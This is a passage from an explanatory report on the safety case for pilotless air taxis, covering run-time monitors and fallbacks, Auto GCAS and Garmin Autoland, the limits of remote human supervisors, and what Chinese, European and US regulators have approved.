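When the complex function fails, an accident can follow in two ways. The monitor may miss the failure, or it may catch it and the fallback may then fail. If r is the function's failure rate, c the share of failures that the monitor catches in time, and q the chance that the fallback fails when needed, then:

dangerous failures per hour = r[(1 − c) + cq]

Take a function that fails once in 10,000 hours, a monitor that catches 999 failures in 1,000 and a fallback that works 999 times in 1,000:

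10⁻⁴ × [0.001 + (0.999 × 0.001)] ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The monitor and fallback have made the function about 500 times safer, but the result is still 200 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. The next table shows what the developer would gain by improving different parts.

| Function fails (r) | Monitor catches (c) | Fallback fails (q) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
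| 10⁻⁴ | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.99999 | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Making the complex function 100 times more reliable reduces the risk 100-fold, but making the fallback 100 times more reliable only halves it, because the failures that the monitor misses remain. Run-time assurance therefore cannot make up for a poor function, and a landing network would still need a good deal of learning assurance.

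Like the earlier calculation for software and a pilot, this one holds only if the failures are independent, and a shared sensor breaks that assumption. Suppose 1% of the function's failures come from a faulty radar that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of them. The rate becomes:

10⁻⁴ × [0.01 + (0.99 × 0.002)] ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is six times the original result. The developer may not discover this in testing. If engineers measure c by inserting software errors into the complex function while the radar works normally, they will still get 0.999.

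### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-documented example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014. In this case, the pilot fills the role of the complex function. The system continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately. If that path is about to meet the terrain, the system takes control and flies the recovery, as an engineer on the project explained to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

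In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

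According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. These rescues show that a simple calculation using trustworthy data can save an aircraft at the last moment. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. That would be a large gain for fighter pilots, but if a monitor and fallback together stopped 98% of the failures in the example above, the remaining rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 2,000 times the limit.

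Air Combat Command reported that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in development tests without a failure. Even if those tests were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would show only that the system fails less than about once in 560 recoveries, with 95% confidence. Confirming the assumed value of q, one failure in 1,000 recoveries, would take about 3,000 recoveries without a failure.

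An F-16 crash in South Korea in May 2023 shows how one fault can disable an automated safety system and also mislead the pilot. According to the US Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the jet lost part of its electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, while in cloud. The power loss disabled the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The main horizon display kept moving as the pilot manoeuvred but showed the wrong attitude, with no warning. It disagreed with the standby instrument, and the pilot became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet above the ground. Investigators never found the cause of the power loss.

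Auto GCAS also has an easier task than the fallback on a pilotless air taxi. It acts when a crash is otherwise almost certain, so the pilot is usually no worse off if it fails. A trained fighter pilot is flying most of the time and can eject. The air taxi's safety case would depend on the fallback working whenever the complex function failed.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands an aeroplane when its pilot cannot. More than 2,000 aeroplanes have it, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport using runway, terrain and weather data, flies a GPS approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It also sends a distress call and then, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, pauses for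 25 seconds so controllers can clear other traffic.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland started automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious throughout. The operator said the pilots left the system on because the situation was complex. AIN reported that the conditions included mountains, cloud and icing.

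Autoland therefore announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio even though both pilots could fly. The Air Current reported that a nearby pilot had recorded one of them saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Autoland landed the aircraft, but its announcement was another kind of false alarm, and its designers had given little thought to what conscious pilots would need.

The landing shows that conventional, deterministic software, which responds the same way to the same inputs, can complete a whole emergency flight, including choosing the airport, but it is only one landing. The FAA approved Autoland on the assumption that the pilots were incapacitated, when passengers would otherwise have little chance of surviving. Garmin could therefore meet lower reliability standards than those for automatic landing on airliners, which require two or three copies of important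 equipment. The approved King Air manual prohibits Autoland in normal operations.

The difference matters because a routine system would be used far more often than an emergency one. If an emergency system failed in one landing out of 1,000, it would still save nearly everyone who needed it. An air taxi that made four landings an hour with the same system would have a failure every 250 hours on average. Reliable Robotics, whose automated Caravan is meant for routine use, told The Air Current that it is designing its system to meet or exceed the existing standards for small aeroplanes and automatic landing.

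Autoland also cannot abandon a landing and try again, and it relies on controllers to clear its path. When the sample flight's destination closes, the fallback would need to detect that the pad is blocked and land elsewhere.

### Wrong information about the world

A monitor can compare an aircraft's path with a limit, but it cannot detect errors in the data it uses unless it has another source of information. Suppose the landing network places the centre of the pad 10 metres to the left of its true position. A monitor that takes the pad's position from the network will calculate that the aircraft is on course for the centre.

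Consistency checks solve part of this problem. In the South Korean crash, the displayed pitch jumped by 18 degrees in less than a second while the pilot was commanding the nose down. A check against the laws of motion could have rejected that reading, but the jump came more than a minute after the power loss. Wrong data that change smoothly are much harder to reject.

A better solution is to give the monitor separate information, such as a satellite position and the surveyed coordinates of the pad. This source can be less accurate than the network's. If it is accurate to 3 metres, it can reveal a 10-metre error but will miss one of 2 metres, so the developer must show that errors too small to detect are harmless. The source must also be independent, because if the developer used the same survey to label the training images and supply the monitor's coordinates, a surveying mistake would shift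 both equally and the monitor would not detect it.

Auto GCAS has a separate source of information in its terrain database, but such a database cannot locate other aircraft because they move. AFRL has developed a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, but before tests planned for 2022 the laboratory said it still lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to share their positions. A data link would not help with the light aeroplane on the sample flight, because that aeroplane broadcasts nothing.

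### Landing with a low battery

Unlike many machines, an air taxi in flight cannot stop when something goes wrong. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) says that a single drone with run-time assurance usually responds by ending the flight or loitering. Ending the flight wherever the aircraft is would be unacceptable with four passengers on board. Loitering drains the battery, and hovering drains it faster because it takes much more power than cruising on wings.

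The fallback therefore has to be a landing, and the monitor has to trigger it while the aircraft can still reach a suitable site. Suppose hovering takes four times as much power as cruising, a reserve pad is four minutes away, and landing there takes one minute of hovering. The aircraft must then keep enough energy for eight minutes of cruising, not counting any safety margin. If it has enough for 12 minutes when the destination closes, it has four minutes' worth to spare, and hovering for one minute while a supervisor considers the options would use all of it.

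The threshold at which the monitor must act changes with the wind, the battery's condition and every turn to avoid traffic. ASTM allows changing thresholds but warns that the calculations may be imprecise, so the developer may need to add a safety margin.

Landing automatically in a small space is also difficult. Skyryse, which plans to offer emergency automatic landing on helicopters, says that flying low, landing in confined areas and managing energy have made such systems extremely difficult to deploy. The company has a commercial interest in stressing the difficulty, but an air taxi landing between buildings would face the same three problems.

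Late in the descent, the aircraft may no longer have enough energy to reach another pad. If the landing network fails then, the fallback has to land it on the same pad using different sensors and software. The fallback can be slower and less precise than the network, but it has to work from any point in the rest of the descent.

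## What can a human supervisor be relied on to do?

A remote supervisor watches the sample flight, although the fallback that lands the air taxi has to work without anyone's help. Developers would like regulators to count on the supervisor as well, because one who reliably caught mistakes would ease the requirements on the equipment, as a pilot on board does now. But a supervisor on the ground perceives less than a pilot on board and may be busy with another aircraft.

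### From the cockpit to the control room

A pilot on board notices things that few sensors measure, such as a burning smell or an unfamiliar vibration. A remote pilot of one aircraft does much the same job from a ground station, but perceives only what the aircraft's cameras and instruments pick up and the radio link carries. A remote supervisor of several aircraft has a different job, which NASA calls supervisory control. The supervisor sets a goal for a computer from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer steers continuously.

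| | Pilot on board | Remote pilot of one aircraft | Remote supervisor of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives | The view outside, instruments, motion, sounds, smells and passengers | Images and readings from one aircraft, slightly delayed | Summaries and alerts from every aircraft, with detail from one at a time |
| Commands | Every control and switch in the cockpit | Heading, height, speed and landing, through the link | A new destination, a cancelled landing or a choice between options |
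| If the link fails | Still sees and flies, but may lose contact with controllers | Sees nothing and controls nothing | Loses one aircraft, or all of them if the fault is in the control room |

A half-second delay in the control link makes it hard to steer an aircraft by hand near the ground in gusty wind, but it hardly affects an order to divert. A supervisor can therefore use a slower link than a remote pilot needs.

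With no link, the aircraft has to follow a plan already stored on board, such as flying to a reserve pad. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft can signal the lost link to controllers with transponder code 7400. The supervisor can still telephone air traffic control and describe the plan, but this helps only if the aircraft then follows it.

### Watching for rare faults

Suppose that once in every 10,000 flight hours, an aircraft develops a dangerous fault that its own systems do not report. A person watching one aircraft for eight hours a day would encounter such a fault about once every 1,250 shifts, or more than five years of work. If the same person watched ten aircraft, the interval would fall to about 125 shifts, but each aircraft would get only a tenth of the attention.

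People find this kind of watching tedious. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey of safety operators in driverless taxis, in which 43.8% said they felt bored and tired after an hour. Those operators sat in the vehicle and could see the road, whereas a supervisor has only screens. Boredom makes constant attention a poor assumption for a safety case, although a bored supervisor will not necessarily miss a fault.

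Aircraft may also be harder to monitor than cars. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared the monitoring of autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in hazardous situations. Participants reported higher workload and lower situation awareness (how well they understood what was happening) when monitoring aircraft. Touch-based cues improved awareness without adding workload, whether or not participants also had a visual display. However, participants rated their own workload and awareness, and a person who misses a hazard may not realise it.

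A supervisor still needs time to respond after an alert sounds. The best-measured comparison is with drivers taking over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of this research, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

In the earlier example of the light aeroplane, the radar and the turn used 12 of the 18 seconds available, so a person would have at most six seconds to respond, with no margin for gusts or errors. An average driver would respond in that time, but a supervisor must first work out which aircraft raised the alert and where the other aeroplane is.

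Supervisors can also lose skills they rarely use. The FAA has encouraged pilots to keep practising manual flying for this reason. A supervisor without flight controls does not hand-fly, but must still be able to diagnose a strange failure and choose a landing site under pressure, and will not use those skills on most shifts. Operators would have to provide that practice in simulators.

### Pilots and non-pilots in an FAA-sponsored experiment

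If people are poor at monitoring automation, one response is to automate more and ask less of them. Martos and Duerksen (2026) tested this idea with two simulated ground stations in an FAA-sponsored study, *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*.

Three instrument-rated pilots with 315 to 7,600 flight hours used a station with conventional displays, an autopilot and simplified hover controls. Three people who had flown only as airline passengers used a more automated station, which followed a stored flight path and handled failures automatically. Everyone had ground training and as much practice as they wanted. Each person operated one aircraft.

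| Task | Three pilots, less automation | Three non-pilots, more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the loading | None could calculate the aircraft's balance with pencil, paper and a simple calculator | All saw the imbalance on a display and had the load moved |
| Fly the final approach to a hover | Flew by hand; one stopped at exactly 10 feet | The automation flew, and all stopped at exactly 10 feet |
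| Notice an aircraft on the runway | Two noticed; the third saw it only while passing over it | All noticed |
| Return after the battery cooling fails | None reached the landing site | The automation brought all three back |
| Return after a battery pack fails | All returned | The automation brought all three back |

The non-pilots stayed closer to the planned path and approached more steadily. But the automation was flying that part of the approach, so their precision is weak evidence of their own ability. The experiment also varied the people and the equipment together. Separating the two effects would have required testing pilots at the more automated station and non-pilots at the other one.

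The loading task was also unequal. The pilots had to do arithmetic they had learned for their licences but now left to an app, while the non-pilots only had to read a display. The pilots' arithmetic is a clear example of a skill fading through disuse, though it is not a flying skill.

The cooling failure is more useful evidence about supervision. A yellow message warned that the battery was getting hot, and the researchers had allowed the pilots about 30 seconds to react. All three pilots saw the message, but they turned back too late, only after deciding that the temperature would not improve. At 70°C the system shut down every rotor to prevent a fire.

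The display showed neither how fast the temperature was rising nor how much time was left, and it turned red only when the flight was already lost. Two of the pilots had extensive experience on airliners, where an amber caution means no immediate action is necessary. When a battery pack failed in the next test, the message was red and all three pilots turned back immediately, though their previous failure may also have made them quicker to act. Either way, an alert to a supervisor should show how much time is left to act.

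The automated station did well against failures its designers had programmed it to handle. Before the trials, the designers had also checked that nothing the operator did could interfere with the emergency return. None of the tasks included a crosswind, a lost link, a second aircraft to supervise or a failure the designers had not foreseen. Each group had three people, so even a large difference between groups could be partly due to chance.

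Martos and Duerksen conclude that someone with only basic ground instruction could eventually operate a passenger aircraft. They also recommend that a person view the landing area in real time and approve every landing at about 50 feet, because databases and sensors may miss a hazard. If the aircraft descends at 5 feet per second, the supervisor has about ten seconds to look and decide.

### One pilot awake in an airliner

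Research on airliners offers better evidence about people who have to act alone. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned research on both from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

Aircraft manufacturers argue that automation can already handle long stretches of cruise, and that new equipment, procedures and training can make up for the absent pilot. An airline would then need fewer pilots on long-haul flights. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) point out in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that a pilot already flies alone when a colleague visits the toilet or takes a permitted nap of up to 45 minutes. The proposed periods of solo flight would last 120 to 150 minutes.

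In September 2024 the consortium tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one scenario in which a passenger became steadily more ill and another in which two hydraulic systems failed. The captain waited elsewhere in the building and returned about two minutes after the other pilot called. The rules barred the captain from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

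In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying alone diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover. Four of those crews later chose a different airport. One pilot had chosen an airport that was closed, and noticed only when he explained his plan to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and discovered this because it set off a second warning.

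During the hydraulic failure, three pilots rated their mental workload from 8 to 10, at or near their limit, while another rated it close to zero. Most of the returning captains broke the 15-minute rule and started to help. Pilots also said that on a real flight they might hesitate to wake a captain without a very good reason.

The captains had not really been asleep, and Rutten and colleagues say that nine crews are too few to estimate how often such errors would happen. But the experiment shows that people under pressure may ignore a procedure that requires them to wait for help or stay out of a decision, and this problem also applies to air taxis.

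The final assessment concluded that the research could not demonstrate safety equivalent to two pilots. One reason was the risk that the only pilot awake might fall ill. In an earlier simulation, an incapacitated pilot's colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no monitoring equipment that could match a person at noticing incapacitation, especially when the illness was partial or subtle. An air taxi operator could reduce this risk by seating supervisors side by side, provided that each has time to notice if the other falls ill.

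Another reason was grogginess after waking, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes, although the project's own sleep experiment found no effect on how crews performed. The assessment also lists the loss of cross-checking and the need for toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks, about as long as one of them would spend alone.

EASA announced that it will not explore either concept until there has been further research and new cockpit technology is available. It redirected its rulemaking towards advanced equipment for two-pilot crews, including functions that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. If this "Smart Cockpit" is shown to improve safety with two pilots on board, it could later support operations with fewer. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) described the decision as a pause.

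Pilots' unions saw the result as support for their position. The international federation IFALPA said its members' concerns were "now supported by science" and that commercial convenience must not compromise safety, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. It accepted that the result was not final. *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), from the trade publication AFM.aero, reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

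The unions have the stronger case for today's cockpits, since anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to show that safety will not suffer. The manufacturers' case for a future cockpit is still unresolved. They did not give the researchers details of several planned systems, so nobody could judge how well those systems would replace the second pilot.

### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

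A remote supervisor may have several aircraft needing help at once, a difficulty that neither the airliner crews nor the people in the FAA-sponsored study faced. NASA's first research on detect-and-avoid displays for uncrewed aircraft did not address it either. That work assumed no more than one aircraft per pilot (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018, *Multi-UAS HITL*).

Wisk wants one supervisor for every three air taxis and considers this ratio essential to affordable fares. It tested the ratio with NASA in a simulation that linked Wisk's laboratory to an air traffic control simulator. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026), the simulated aircraft flew instrument routes between two airports near San Francisco, and NASA's controllers spoke directly to Wisk's supervisors in routine and abnormal situations. Wisk measured response times,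 awareness and workload, but its announcement included no results, so it does not show that the ratio is safe.

According to Aerospace America, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology flew five drones at once with a separate supervisor for each, then ran simulations in which one person monitored several. Operators said they could deal with only one problem at a time and would need automation to handle the routine work. They worried about the amount of information when they saw a static mock-up of a display for ten aircraft. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display.

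A consultant who heard the results took four aircraft per operator as a practical limit. The evidence for this limit is weak, because nobody in the study supervised ten moving aircraft. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depends on what the operator has to do.

A supervisor's workload and awareness may depend more on the number of problems than on the number of aircraft. Saephan and Sadler (2025) note that both are generally sensitive to fleet size, but that a NASA working group has suggested exceptions are the real cause. Ten air taxis in calm weather could be easier to supervise than two with failing batteries.

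### A supervisor who is busy a quarter of the time

Suppose one person supervises ten air taxis, each of which needs attention once every two hours for three minutes. In two hours the supervisor spends 30 minutes on them:

10 × 3 minutes ÷ 120 minutes = 25%

If the events are independent, about 25% of them would arrive while the supervisor is busy, and those would wait about two minutes on average. With three air taxis, the supervisor would be busy only 7.5% of the time.

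Switching attention also takes time. If the supervisor needs an extra minute to understand each new situation, each event takes four minutes and the share of time spent busy rises to 33%.

Sharing the work helps on an ordinary day. If three supervisors look after 30 air taxis together and whoever is free takes the next event, the chance that all three are busy is only about 4%, even though each works as hard as before. But the supervisor who responds may know nothing about that aircraft's flight so far.

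These estimates are optimistic because storms and network faults affect many aircraft at once. In any three-minute period, each of the ten air taxis has a 2.5% chance of needing attention. If these chances were independent, the probability of all ten needing it in the same period would be about 10⁻¹⁶, but a summer thunderstorm over the city-centre vertiport could easily cause this.

If the supervisor took the ten aircraft in turn, the last would wait 27 minutes. The air taxi in an earlier example had four minutes of spare energy when its destination closed. If each aircraft had the same margin, only the first would receive a decision in time, because the supervisor would not finish with the second until the sixth minute. Even in a fleet of three, the second and third aircraft would get their decisions too late. A network fault could be worse, because it could cause all the alerts and prevent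 the supervisor from answering them.

### What "manage by exception" is worth in a safety case

In the earlier worked example, a pilot on board recovered from 999 software errors in 1,000. Under "manage by exception" (JARUS level 4), a supervisor who waits for alerts from ten aircraft cannot match that rate when problems need an immediate response, because the supervisor is already busy in one case out of four.

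The longer a problem can wait, the more a supervisor can help. The next table applies a standard queueing formula to the ten air taxis. It assumes that events are independent and take exactly three minutes each, that the link never fails, and that the supervisor makes no mistakes.

| How long the problem can wait | Chance that it waits too long | Greatest possible reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
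| Not at all | 25% | 4 times |
| 3 minutes | 4% | 27 times |
| 6 minutes | 0.4% | 240 times |

Link outages also limit how much a supervisor can reduce risk. If the link is down for one minute in every 1,000, even a perfect supervisor with nothing else to do could reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1,000. The reduction is smaller if the fault that endangers the aircraft also tends to break the link.

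On the sample flight, a developer should therefore claim no credit for the supervisor in the encounter with the light aeroplane. The developer can claim some credit for the supervisor's role in choosing a new landing site, provided that the aircraft has already selected a safe pad and will fly there unless told otherwise. The supervisor might know of a better pad, perhaps after calling the vertiport. But the flight must remain safe if the supervisor doesn't answer, so the credit is only for improving the outcome, not for preventing a crash.

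It would be hard for one supervisor to approve every landing for a fleet of ten. If each air taxi lands four times an hour and each approval takes 30 seconds, the supervisor spends 20 minutes of every hour on landings. Landings and the other events together keep the supervisor busy 58% of the time, and two aircraft may reach 50 feet at the same moment. Martos and Duerksen would allow an observer at the landing site to give the approval, which would solve this problem but require staff at every vertiport.

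A supervisor's response to unforeseen events is the hardest contribution to assess, as it is for a pilot on board. The FAA warns that managing such events becomes difficult or impossible for pilots once their tasks are autonomous. A supervisor who can only order a diversion or cancel a landing has few ways to improvise. A regulator could welcome the supervisor's help in these events as an extra margin without letting the developer count it toward meeting a probability limit.

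Even when a problem can wait, the developer needs evidence that real supervisors notice the alert, understand it and make a good decision before the deadline. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) call for relevant and reproducible research on new ways of dividing work between people and machines. Useful trials would include long, uneventful shifts before a fault, alerts from every aircraft within the same minute, and a communication link that fails while the supervisor is deciding.

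## What have American, European and Chinese regulators approved or proposed?

EHang's EH216-S is the only pilotless passenger aircraft that any of these regulators has certified, and its Chinese certificate called for at least two remote operators per aircraft. Wisk wants US approval for one supervisor for every three aircraft. China began by certifying a small aircraft and tightly limiting where it could fly. The FAA is reviewing projects individually, and the EU is writing general rules for AI across aviation.

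### China's rules for the EH216-S

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) accepted EHang's application for the EH216-S in January 2021. It had no airworthiness rules for aircraft that carry passengers without a pilot, so it issued special conditions for the EH216-S in February 2022. China then shared an English version with other governments through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards. That version, *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), is an information paper, so its presence on ICAO's website does not mean that ICAO approved the aircraft.

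The conditions cover the aircraft, its ground control station and the data links between them. They apply to an all-electric design with no more than two seats and a weight below 650 kilograms. Much of the text resembles the rules for ordinary aircraft, including a requirement that the aircraft be controllable without exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength, although nobody on board can fly it. Other parts cover tasks that cannot be left to an onboard pilot, such as detecting other aircraft, informing passengers and responding to a lost data link.

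CAAC described its strategy as based on operational risk, meaning that the requirements take account of where and how the aircraft flies. This works well for people on the ground, because a crash in an empty field is unlikely to hit anyone. It helps passengers much less, because although keeping other traffic away protects them from a collision, a flight control failure is as dangerous for them over a field as over a city.

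EHang said in August 2023 that it had finished all the planned tests, 31 months after CAAC accepted its application (AviTrader, *EHang completes tests for EH216-S type certification*, 2023). CAAC confirmed this and said its own review team had carried out a certification flight test (Warwick, *CAAC*). The confirmation is better evidence than a company announcement, but to judge the aircraft's safety, an outsider also needs the results, including how often components failed and how EHang checked its software.

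CAAC issued the type certificate on 12 October 2023. Its *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023) describes the aircraft and its limits but gives no failure rate or test results. Some popular descriptions of the aircraft do not match the data sheet.

| Subject | CAAC's data sheet, October 2023 | Company claims and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 90 km/h in level flight and never above 105 km/h | A maximum of 130 km/h, which CAAC lists as the design speed |
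| Control link | LTE, the technology of 4G mobile networks | 5G |
| Flight over water | Prohibited, even for an emergency landing | A 22-kilometre demonstration across the Qiongzhou Strait in December 2025 |
| Safety record | Not included | Almost 100,000 safe flights by the EH216 series |

The flight count comes from EHang. The other entries in the last column come from *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* (Moran, 2026), which took the speed from EHang's published specification. The differences do not prove that anyone broke the rules, because CAAC may have revised the limits since 2023, and the aircraft that crossed the strait had a new solid-state battery, so was not the version in the original data sheet.

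### Where the EH216-S could fly

The original certificate allowed flights only in daylight and in airspace set aside for the aircraft. The aircraft had to stay over sparsely populated areas, within sight of the remote crew and no more than 120 metres above the ground. It was not allowed to fly in rain, snow, fog, icing, thunderstorms or sandstorms, or when the temperature was below 5°C or above 40°C. It had to land with at least a quarter of its battery charge left.

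The sample flight would break several of these limits. It crosses a city in airspace shared with a light aeroplane, and in 15 minutes even an EH216-S at its top speed in level flight would travel 22.5 kilometres, far beyond the sight of anyone at the vertiport. The tight limits allowed CAAC to approve a pilotless aircraft without first settling how one should operate over a busy city.

In March 2025, CAAC gave operator certificates to two companies, EHang General Aviation in Guangzhou and Heyi Aviation in Hefei. Heyi, also known as Hey Airlines, is a joint venture between EHang and Hefei's state-assets regulator. According to businessaviation.aero's *Ehang receives Air Operator Certificates for its EH216-S*, CAAC issued the Hefei certificate under Part 92, its safety rules for uncrewed aircraft. Moran writes that the flights allowed at these sites carry one passenger each, hover and circle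 inside a set zone, and return to the pad they left from.

The Hefei site, Luogang Park, is in a large city. CAAC may have counted the park as sparsely populated or changed that limit after 2023, but the original data sheet cannot show which.

### How much of the flight is pre-programmed

People make most of the decisions about an EH216-S flight before it takes off. EHang (2026) reports that the aircraft flew "along pre-programmed routes" at a public demonstration in Hong Kong in August 2026. CAAC's special conditions for the ground station cover choosing and carrying out a flight plan separately from manual flight. On a circuit at Guangzhou or Hefei, the route, height and landing pad are known in advance.

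The EH216-S's software must still keep the aircraft steady in gusts by changing the speeds of its 16 motors, detect faults and follow a plan if the link fails. Nobody in the cabin can take over, because it has no controls. The aircraft is therefore near the top of the JARUS scale for holding itself steady and on course, but it is near the bottom for choosing a destination.

Hand-written software can do all of these jobs, and none of the headings in the special conditions deals with machine learning. The EH216-S is therefore a precedent for flying passengers without a pilot on board, but a weak one for approving a neural network that finds a landing pad or chooses an alternative.

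The certificate is also a weak precedent for cutting staff, because a flight with one passenger needs at least two remote operators. One Wisk supervisor overseeing three full aircraft would be responsible for 12 passengers, or 24 times as many per person on the ground.

### Chinese operations in 2026

Evidence from EHang and from a reporter who visited the Hefei site contradicts several reports that the company already sells flights to the public. One of them, New Atlas' *FAA greenlights eVTOL aircraft operations across the USA*, dates commercial passenger service to 2023. In another, Moran wrote in July 2026 that tickets were on sale for 299 yuan, or about $41.

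In March 2026, EHang (2026) told investors that it expected commercial operations to begin that month. By June, EHang (2026) was describing "routine internal trial commercial operations" and said it was working with CAAC to meet additional requirements before selling tickets. CAAC had issued training requirements for remote pilots of large uncrewed aircraft only in May, and EHang was waiting for approval of its own training programme. Both operators had therefore held their certificates for more than a year before China had a national training standard for these pilots.

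*商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (Wu, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily based partly on a mid-July visit to Luogang Park, says people could book trial flights there through an app, but the operator did not have permission to sell tickets to the general public. According to the same report, EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, told investors in August that a serious accident involving a piloted light sport aircraft in late June had delayed the Hefei approval. He said the accident had no direct connection with EHang's aircraft but had made regulators more cautious about the whole industry. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. In late November, *EHang Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, still described regular paid service as slower than hoped.

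EHang said in June that the two operators together had completed more than 3,000 missions since receiving their certificates. In September an executive at its Hefei branch said the company had completed more than 5,000 passenger flights in that city alone (Yan, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*). The two figures may not be directly comparable, since they could start from different dates or count different kinds of flight.

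Even the largest figure says little about very rare failures. If all of the almost 100,000 flights lasted 25 minutes, the longest flight time in EHang's specification, the fleet would have flown about 42,000 hours. With no dangerous failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be:

3 ÷ 42,000 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

This is about 70,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. The true rate could be far lower, but there have been too few flights to show it. The count also covers a series of aircraft in 23 countries, so not all of the hours apply to the certified version.

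### Wisk's Generation 6

Wisk (2025) announced the first flight of its Generation 6 aircraft on 16 December 2025. The aircraft took off vertically in Hollister, California, hovered and made some stabilised manoeuvres. Wisk has applied for a type certificate for it and calls it the first autonomous passenger aircraft to be a candidate for US certification.

The flight tested the airframe, motors and basic flight controls. Wisk was still developing its detect-and-avoid and navigation systems, which do most of what a pilot now does by sight and judgement. Its engineers learned a great deal from more than 1,750 test flights of five earlier generations of aircraft, but the FAA will need evidence from the design that Wisk wants to sell.

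Wisk planned to test take-offs, landings and low-speed stability first, then higher speeds and the transition to wing-borne flight. Its public milestones in 2026 included a place in a federal pilot project in Texas, the NASA simulation with one supervisor for three aircraft, and the sale to Archer, but no FAA decision on whether Generation 6 is safe.

Reim reports in *Wisk Starts Long Journey Toward Autonomous eVTOL Certification* that Wisk, before the aircraft's first flight, hoped to certify it and use it for autonomous air taxi flights before 2030. Joby's schedule suggests this would be difficult. Joby expects a little over two years between its first piloted transition and the start of the FAA's certification flights. If Wisk made its first transition at the end of 2026 and kept to Joby's pace, its certification flights would start in early 2029. If they took six to 18 months, Wisk would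 finish between the second half of 2029 and the second half of 2030. Wisk also has to prove several functions that Joby can leave to a pilot.

In 2024 the FAA published final airworthiness criteria for Joby's and Archer's aircraft, but both have a pilot. The FAA and Wisk have to agree on requirements for Wisk's Generation 6, which has no cockpit. For example, if the aircraft has to choose its own emergency landing place after a serious loss of thrust, the FAA will have to decide how good that choice must be and how Wisk should prove it.

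### Reliable Robotics' cargo system

Reliable Robotics is modifying the Cessna Caravan, which already has a type certificate. In the US, this requires a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change and its effects on the rest of the aircraft. The FAA can concentrate on the new flight computers, actuators, sensors and control link. It does not need new proof that the wing is strong enough unless the new equipment affects it.

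This makes the project easier to certify, but its critical functions still need strong evidence because a cargo aircraft with nobody on board can kill people on the ground or in another aircraft. The automation also has to work with an airframe designed around a pilot, including mechanical controls normally moved by hand.

Cargo flights would fit the FAA's preference for starting with functions whose failure does less harm and learning from them. If the Caravan flies routinely with nobody on board, Reliable Robotics can collect evidence on lost links, diversions and communication with air traffic controllers before carrying passengers.

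### Flights before certification in the United States

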